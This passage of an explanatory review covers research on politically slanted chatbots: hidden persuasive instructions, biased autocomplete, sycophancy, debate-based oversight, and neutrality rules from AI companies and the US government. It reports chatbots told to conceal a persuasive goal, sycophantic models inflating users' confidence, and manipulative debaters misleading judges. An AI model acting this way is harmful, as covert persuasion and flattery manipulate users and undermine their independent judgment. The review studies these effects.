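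Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), barely distinguishable from zero. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued the point shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Part of the explanation is that the topic seldom came up. Four in ten people in the slanted group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. Being in that group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly:

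0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The conversations with hidden arguments had a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People who had more of the hidden-argument conversations didn't change their minds more.

Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages. The instruction changed perceived slant more than opinions, whereas in the study by Fisher and colleagues, opinions changed even though almost half of the users didn't notice any slant. People in the long trial had more chances to notice the chatbot returning to one subject, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasive information.

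A smaller test on the same platform shows that hidden slant can change opinions, so the low effect has another cause. In one of the early weeks, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable view of it or a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A company that quietly slanted its chatbot would probably have most influence on users who were already asking about the topic.

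### Slanted suggestions while writing

An autocomplete tool can make suggestions on a topic without having to bring it up, because the user is already writing about it. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in Science Advances, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

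In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. Some got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, and could accept each one by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than those of people who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had more effect than a list of the same arguments that another group read before writing.

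The other experiment used GPT-4 and four topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. People who used the slanted tool moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. Most people who saw slanted suggestions called the tool reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

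The act of writing may itself change opinions. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or have the tool's arguments more readily in mind. The last explanation best fits the finding that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants in the testing experiment who accepted none of the suggested text, since they had no borrowed sentences to match their views to or infer them from. The tool could still have influenced the sentences they wrote themselves, so the other explanations remain possible.

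Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports an earlier experiment by Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. The newer experiments extend the finding to more divisive topics and also test warnings.

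### Which warnings help

In the experiment with four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the tool's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their views.

Warnings have worked better in conversations. DiGiuseppe and Robison designed their experiment on economic misconceptions mainly to test whether perceived slant makes a model less persuasive. The model, instructed to remain truthful, argued for the view of most economists over three rounds. Beforehand, one group saw no message, a second read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and a third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth group read the third group's message and also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that seemed to place him on that party's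 side.

With no message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message it fell by 0.86, which makes the model 28% less persuasive:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 0.28

The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The model had the same instructions in every group, so the warning must have changed how people responded to the model. In the transcripts, people who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more, and they showed little sign of simply dismissing what they read. In this case, the warning left more people believing something that most economists consider false.

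Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning without a party label on 3,208 Americans. It explained that people can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that answers may emphasise one side. Opinions changed by 48% less than without a warning, and naming which way the model would argue made no further difference. The 48% may be somewhat too high, because the pooled reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, against an average shift of 8.4 points without a warning, although the two averages weight the experiments differently. Trust in AI did not fall significantly.

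Labeling a chatbot as AI reduces its persuasive effect much less than disclosing its instructions does. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100, with or without a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

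| What people learned beforehand | Task | Effect on opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's suggestions are biased | Writing an essay | No reduction |
| AI systems may have some bias | Conversation on economics | No reduction |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | Conversation on economics | 23% smaller |
| The same, with details about Altman | Conversation on economics | 28% smaller |
| People can prompt models to persuade | Conversation on US politics | About half |
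| The chatbot is an AI | Conversation on UK policy | No reduction |
| The chatbot is an AI with these persuasive instructions | Conversation on UK policy | About half |

The messages that worked in conversation gave people a reason to suspect a motive or a hostile source, while those that failed contained little they didn't already know. In every group that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied, at least 98% of people knew they had talked to a chatbot, even without a label. People who learned of the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing, which matches the transcripts from the economics experiment.

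The failure with autocomplete is harder to explain, since those participants learned of a specific bias. Perhaps a person writing an essay has no opponent to argue with, and the tool's ideas mix with their own. Timing may also matter, because someone who realises only at the end of a conversation that the model was slanted has already taken in its arguments. That could be why detecting the slant gave no visible protection in the study by Fisher and colleagues. But a warning before writing also failed, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

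### When agreement looks like fairness

People are less likely to notice bias that matches their own views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Participants preferred the chatbots that agreed and saw them as unbiased, but saw the ones that disagreed as highly biased. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less so. The one-sided presentation of facts caused the effect on opinions, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. Removing the validation might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant to use without reducing its polarising effect.

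These users probably knew that the chatbot agreed with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could correctly say whether a chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. They recognised agreement more reliably than disagreement, possibly because the chatbots disagreed respectfully. People can notice that a chatbot shares their view without perceiving it as slanted, since they may conclude that it is simply right.

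The same mistake occurs outside politics. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in Science in which people often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when the models only echoed the users' views. Models may also inflate people's confidence without a sycophantic prompt. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found, with 557 participants, that an unmodified model did so about as much as one prompted to be sycophantic.

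A chatbot that seems biased can still change minds. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 59% of people changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their view. The study had only 83 participants, and only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. But if users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, few may choose the kind most likely to change their minds.

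These results conflict much less than they seem to with the finding that readers on both sides approve of balanced answers. A chatbot that opposes everything a user believes isn't balanced, and the readers in the study by Stray and colleagues objected to slant mainly when it went against them.

The settings differ too. Stray's readers judged a single answer to a stranger's question, but people in a conversation have stated their own views and may take disagreement personally. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed people two answers together, a comparison chatbot users usually don't have. A direct test would have people discuss their own views with an agreeing, opposing or balanced chatbot, then show the transcripts to other people with the same views. If the participants saw more slant in the balanced chatbot than the readers did, the likely reason would be that it had contradicted them personally.

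People don't always see a chatbot that agrees with them as fair. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with chatbots. Some of the chatbots adapted their stance to the user's, and some paid compliments. People could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please them. When a chatbot changes its position during the conversation, users can compare the new position with the old one, which they can't do if it agrees from the first message.

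## Does hearing both sides argued help people judge what is true?

People usually judge factual questions more accurately after two models argue for opposite answers than after one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. This is mainly because fewer people abandon a correct answer. Those who start out wrong change their minds about equally often in both cases. The experiments used questions with a correct answer, so they provide little evidence about questions of value. None of the experiments described here compared a debate with a single balanced answer.

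### Debate and consultancy

In a debate experiment, researchers give two copies of a model a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and tell each copy to defend a different answer. The copies typically argue for three rounds, and then a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

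Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same kind of interaction.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a country has abolished the death penalty, and it has not. A model defending the wrong answer might cite an abolition bill. In a debate, the opponent can reply that parliament rejected the bill. The judge in a consultancy, who hears from only one model, would have to ask the right question to learn this.

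Proponents of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false case needs many claims that fit together, while the opponent has to expose only one of them. This advantage disappears if the opponent misses the flaw, or if the judge can't tell which of two confident accounts is true. Two copies of one model may also share a false belief.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

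The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants were versions of GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model. They could read the story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Software marked which quotes were genuine.

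| Judges | Correct with no help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. When human judges made mistakes in debates, the most common cause was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotes. In consultancies, human judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

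Much of the benefit may have come from the quotes, which gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a different story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate more widely, using models as judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge couldn't see a relevant text. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the advantage over answering alone was small or absent.

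### Controversial claims about COVID-19

People often have prior opinions about public health, which they don't have about an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned either one copy of GPT-4o (a consultancy) or two (a debate) over three rounds, and then answered again. The models could cite relevant sources. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

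| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points from debate, measured from where they started. The paper's summary gives the improvement from debate as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures are the gaps between debate and consultancy afterwards. The two groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.13).

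Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than if they had always said 50%. They were overconfident in both conditions, especially when more than 80% sure.

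### A 2026 study of unfamiliar science

The closest thing to a replication is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example on whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then answered a narrower question before and after one debate or consultancy.

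Among 92 people who read a debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 who had a consultancy, in which only one side is argued, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and given the small sample, its final score is not clearly better than guessing.

How often people changed their answers is a fairer comparison because it accounts for the different starting points. These percentages follow from the figures in the two papers.

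| Study and method | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

In both studies, consultancy corrected mistakes at least as often as debate did, which makes sense because about half of the consultants were arguing for the correct answer. But the other half talked many people out of correct answers, and having an opponent in the debates apparently prevented much of this.

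People whose general beliefs were mistaken were no harder to correct. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who held the false general belief corrected about a third of their wrong answers after a debate (13 of 36), as did those who held the true one (6 of 18). Accuracy rose more in the first group, by 24 points compared with 9, but that group also had more wrong answers to correct. In the COVID-19 study, sceptics corrected 46% of their wrong answers after a debate, and mainstream judges corrected 43%.

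Confidence in the particular answer seems to matter more. Rahman and colleagues found that debate corrected 62% of wrong answers people had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those given with high confidence.

### How often the single adviser is wrong

Consultancy is an easy method to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Most people wouldn't keep using a chatbot that unreliable. In the COVID-19 study, judges gave the correct answer 84% of the time when the consultant was defending it and 37% when the consultant was defending the wrong one. If a consultant is right with probability *p*, the judge's expected accuracy is roughly:

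0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

If a consultant is right about 70% of the time, judges would also be right about 70% of the time, as they were after debates. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time. A single adviser that is usually right could therefore leave people better informed than a debate. This calculation assumes that people respond to a model's own mistakes as they do to wrong answers it was told to defend. Carro and colleagues' results also suggest that a single adviser could be more useful. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered about 85% of the study's questions correctly on their own, far more than people did after reading a debate.

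People can have difficulty knowing whether an adviser is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed five reasoning questions with a model that had argued for either correct or incorrect answers in every earlier conversation. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the unreliable model. A debate is most useful when people get no feedback, because one of the two debaters always defends the correct answer.

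### Rhetoric and weak judges

People who hear both sides can still be swayed by a manipulative style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not its suspect was guilty. Only 30% of readers could identify the manipulated side, and those readers sided with it less often than the others did (48% against 63%).

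The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one model's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They also didn't test consultancy, where one model argues a side unopposed, and the same tricks might work better there. People were correct more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% versus 41%), but this is weak evidence that order matters. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier.

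Results for model judges are more mixed. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did, and its accuracy reached 78.5% when it had a persona based on a human judge and the debaters knew that persona. In the study by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

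*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a judge would plausibly gain little from a critic that knows no more than it does.

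### Why questions of value are different

None of these results shows that a debate would help someone decide whether the death penalty is right. Researchers measure a judge's accuracy against known answers, and this question has none. Debate is also expected to favour the truth because each side can expose the other's false claims, but here both sides can argue their positions without making any. A debate that moved readers towards abolition would show that the case for abolition was persuasive, but not that the readers had judged well.

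*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same team, ran debates on 145 moral and other contested questions, but could measure only who won. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior stance mattered, though one side of a dilemma may also have had better arguments. Models won more often when defending the side they already favoured, so a debate between two copies of one model could tilt towards that model's default position, even with equal time for each side.

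Debate could still help with the factual parts of a divisive question, such as whether executions deter murder. Without scoring readers' final opinion of the death penalty, researchers could check whether readers' beliefs about deterrence became more accurate or whether readers could describe the opposing case better.

### How a debate differs from a balanced answer

A balanced answer is most like the opening statements of a debate. It has no opponent with a reason to attack each claim. This may matter little to a reader asking about the death penalty. But if one side relies on a false statistic, a balanced answer could present it alongside a true one without correcting it, whereas an opposing debater would try to expose it.

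This benefit may not require long exchanges. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening assessment, the judges did just as well. This suggests a balanced answer might help people judge facts if it included an independent check of each side's claims. However, the judges in that experiment were models, and the critic could agree with a correct solution, whereas a balanced answer has to argue for both sides.

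A direct test would give people the same factual question with a debate, a balanced answer made from the same arguments, or the model's own best answer. All three would need to be the same length, because Khan and colleagues' debates ran up to 900 words and Stray and colleagues' balanced answers were about 150. The test should also include questions the model gets wrong, since an opposing argument can add the most there.

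## When should a model take a side, and when should it stay balanced?

Most published rules allow a model to argue for one side when the user asks, and otherwise call for balance or objectivity. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all make this distinction, though they differ on what a company running a chatbot may decide for its users. The distinction works well for a debate speech, but it gives less guidance when one answer is clearly right or when a hidden instruction determines the side.

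### Requested and unrequested sides

A student who asks a model for a speech against the death penalty knows that it will leave things out. If the student asks whether executions deter murder and gets the same speech, the answer is misleading because nothing warns them that it is one-sided. Refusing to write the requested speech would put the AI company's judgment of what the student should read ahead of the student's own.

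It isn't always clear whether a user has asked for a side. When Törnberg and Schimmel began their questions with "As a conservative Republican", the answers moved sharply towards Republican views, though the phrase only described the user. Asking a model for an argument is also different from asking for its opinion. Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without expressing personal opinions. A user can therefore ask Claude to argue for abolishing the death penalty, but usually won't get Claude's own view.

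One-sided text often reaches people who didn't request it. A campaign worker who asks for a speech knows it is one-sided, but voters who come across it online may not. A user's request therefore can't justify every use of the text.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral terms where possible, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". On request, Claude should also give the best case for "most viewpoints", though Anthropic didn't specify there which ones are excluded. One character trait used in Claude's training discourages rhetoric that could serve as political advertising or propaganda. A good persuasive essay could serve as either, so giving the best case conflicts with this trait when a user wants a text that will persuade real voters.

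These standards apply to Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that build on Claude through its API can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. According to Anthropic's 2026 update on election safeguards, the constitution includes the principle that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. During training, Anthropic rewards answers that reflect such principles.

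The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Much of the document consists of defaults that developers and users can override. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists two that concern stance, both of which were user-level rules: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".

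That level matters because only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. Context can also override a guideline, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. Under the user-level standard, the model should write a speech against the death penalty if a user asks for one, but should still answer objectively if a user just words a question angrily. OpenAI's own tests found that charged wording made answers less objective, so its models have not fully met the standard.

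In ChatGPT, personalisation isn't supposed to override any rule above the guideline level. A version of ChatGPT that remembered a user's politics and slanted its answers to match would break this commitment. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) similarly says that user settings can change the tone of an answer but "don't change the facts".

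OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models should follow the ranking of instructions even when some people disagree with the result, and gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as the reasons. But OpenAI's rules also prohibit helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. A model could probably write a campaign speech, but not thousands of messages designed to exploit particular voters' fears.

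### What the US government requires of the models it buys

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued in July, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

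A model can therefore write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one. The exemption also covers unprompted judgments, as long as users can easily find out about them, and the order lets vendors show this by disclosing the system prompt or other documentation. Read literally, the exemption would allow a chatbot with an openly conservative or progressive system prompt. But the order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that sentence contains no exemption, so an openly slanted chatbot might still violate the order.

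The order's examples are one-sided. The only ideology it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. A balanced answer on the death penalty would normally include the argument that courts apply it unequally by race, but a vendor that followed the order's examples closely might train a model to leave out that argument.

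Later texts mostly dropped the reference to DEI. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, repeats the exemption without mentioning DEI in the principle. For every language model, agencies must ask the vendor for a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that want more information can also ask for system prompts and tests with opposite requests. An official could therefore use a slanted chatbot without anyone in the agency having seen its system prompt. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

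The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) most clearly distinguishes taking a side on request from taking one unprompted. Its contract clause requires that default answers not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective".

| Rules | When nobody asks for a side | When the user asks for one | What deployers or vendors may do |
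|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Balanced information and no unsolicited opinions | The best case for most viewpoints | Configure Claude to reflect their own values, within the usage policy |
| OpenAI | An objective point of view | Perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion | Override the default, within OpenAI's higher-ranked rules |
| Executive order | No partisan judgments built in on purpose | Exempt | Include judgments that users can readily see |
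| Department of Energy | No party, ideology or viewpoint favoured | Exempt if the request is explicit | Must describe the system prompt if the government asks |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, repeatedly changed the wording of its proposed AI contract clause in 2026. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned intentional partisan judgments, with no exception for those a user requested. It also barred models from refusing work because of a company's own policies. A contractor could therefore have had to supply a partisan speech on request and then argue that the speech wasn't its own partisan judgment. The June draft removed the reference to DEI but kept the two principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

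The final clause took effect on 19 October, and a formal rulemaking process will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA dropped the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. The word "unsolicited" keeps the distinction between taking a side when asked and doing so unasked, though much will depend on how the government designs its tests.

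Civil-liberties groups have objected to this use of the government's buying power. In comments on the March draft, EFF (2026), a digital-rights organisation, and three other groups accused the administration of trying to "weaponize the federal procurement process" to influence how companies develop AI. According to the order, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy untruthful ones. That argument is reasonable for a product made only for officials, but less convincing if developers sell the same model to everyone, because the government's preferences could then shape the answers ordinary users get.

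### Grok and the deployer's instructions

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a July 2025 exchange in which a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and a new version released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". The user had not asked for either view, and the second answer shows how a deployer can introduce a position that looks like the model's own.

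Musk had promised a politically neutral Grok, but hasty changes led it to adopt the name "MechaHitler" and a range of extreme views, as Andrew Hall writes in Free Systems. xAI's system prompt at the time included a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims, but that line doesn't mention Hitler or name any position. A model that follows it has to infer what kind of speaker would be politically incorrect, and the studies of personas found that models readily add views the prompt never mentioned.

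The prompt may not be the whole explanation. xAI deleted the line, which suggests the company suspected it was causing trouble, but a similar line soon returned. Brookings thinks changes in training most likely caused Grok's broader move to the right. It cites a New York Times comparison in which answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right between the May and July versions. Even so, one of the two quizzes Brookings gave Grok classed it as an "establishment liberal".

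Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders could see that it had changed them. But a slant that comes from training can't be seen in a published prompt. Vendors that rely on disclosing the system prompt to satisfy the executive order could leave out the main source of a model's slant, so buyers also need to test the model's answers.

### Arguments about balance

The main argument for balance is that people should reach their own conclusions. Fisher and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree, that it's often hard to know which view is best, and that most models serve a broad public. But if one answer is clearly right, presenting the alternatives as equally valid misinforms people.

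Hall argues that a model should set out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on competing values, but should state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming. As an example, Hall cites a February 2024 exchange in which a user asked Google's Gemini who had harmed society more, Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini answered that both were bad and that individuals should decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed the problem.

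The Gemini question fits neither category neatly. "Harmed society more" involves a value judgment, so a model told to balance every question of value could have given the same bad answer. Anthropic's wording handles the case better because it calls for several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and there is a strong moral consensus about Hitler. But moral consensus can be wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, the same rule would have let a model present slavery as acceptable and leave out the case for abolition. Letting users request the best case for unpopular views is only a partial safeguard, because it helps only those who already know what to ask for.

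Someone also has to decide which questions are settled. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing how to respond, and acknowledge that it works easily for "Where can I vote?" but less well for "Is climate change caused by human activity?". The scientific evidence for human causation is overwhelming, but Americans often treat the question as a test of party loyalty. A model would give a balanced answer if its developer went by public disagreement, and would say yes if its developer went by scientific evidence. Scientific evidence is the better standard for questions of fact, since disagreement among voters doesn't make the evidence weaker. Readers in the PARETO study rarely complained of false balance, but its questions were all about values.

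Requiring balance can also lead people to avoid a topic. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall notes that many people believe it led stations to avoid those issues, since covering one side meant finding time for the other. A chatbot can add another side with almost no effort, so this pressure should be weaker. But refusing to answer is even easier, and a company worried about accusations of bias may prefer it.

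Critics also say that neutrality protects the status quo, and Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. This is a strong objection to silence but a weaker one to a balanced answer. In a country where the death penalty is legal and most citizens support it, a balanced answer gives abolitionists half the space, which is probably more than they get in public debate. The objection still applies when an answer presents current law as normal and any change as needing special justification.

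Choosing which sides to present can also bias an answer. An answer with one paragraph for keeping the death penalty and one for abolishing it leaves out people who would keep it only for terrorism. Fisher and colleagues recommend including every reasonable view, but the idea comes from John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. The best response is for developers to make their choices public. Hall wants them to document when a model defaults to neutrality, when it states a conclusion, and how it handles uncertainty. Outside organisations would then check whether developers had explained their choices clearly, without dictating the choices themselves.

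### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, partly because the political spectrum has no neutral point. They also argue that the idea of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can fully confirm that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the model developer's intentions are hidden. Training data and human raters also introduce biases, and because models write with some randomness, even a model with no average slant can produce a slanted answer.

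Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways developers can still approximate it. They judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control.

| Approximation | What happens | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering directly | Clarity, user control |
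| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The model gives similar answers whatever it knows about the user | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Users get a model that matches their politics | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The company discloses the model's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
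| Neutrality through diversity | Different models give different views | Safety, clarity |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and some depend on the case. For example, the researchers rate refusal as fair, but a model that refuses only one side's requests is biased. Refusing can also keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Models don't always keep refusing, either. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, most chose an answer after being told once or twice to pick one. Gemini consistently refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor.

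A model can bias a user even when it avoids taking a side. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone asking how much of a budget should go to schools. A model that replies with the current share, say 30%, hasn't answered the question, but the user may take the figure as a recommendation. Presenting every view avoids this problem, but the answer can become long and tiring to read, and it can give weak claims too much credibility.

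Disclosing a slant lets users discount it, but the slanted content can still influence them. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, showing people a chatbot's persuasive instructions halved its effect on their opinions.

A choice of models with different slants is appealing because readers have long chosen among newspapers in this way, and it respects companies' freedom of speech. But users need to know each model's slant, and they may not be able to judge it from the marketing. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets in the Brookings test, yet its answers were left of centre on both quizzes. Gab's Arya was the most conservative model on the quizzes, but the Washington Post found that half of its short answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Arya also gave different answers to 42.5% of the quiz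 questions when Brookings repeated them.

Uniform neutrality lacks only user control, and letting users ask for a side restores much of that control. Anthropic and OpenAI describe a similar combination, in which the default doesn't depend on the user's politics and the model gives one-sided answers on request. This approach also partly answers the argument that neutrality is impossible, because a developer can check whether supporters of each side get equally good help, as Paired Prompts does, without deciding where the political centre is. Default answers still need a separate check.
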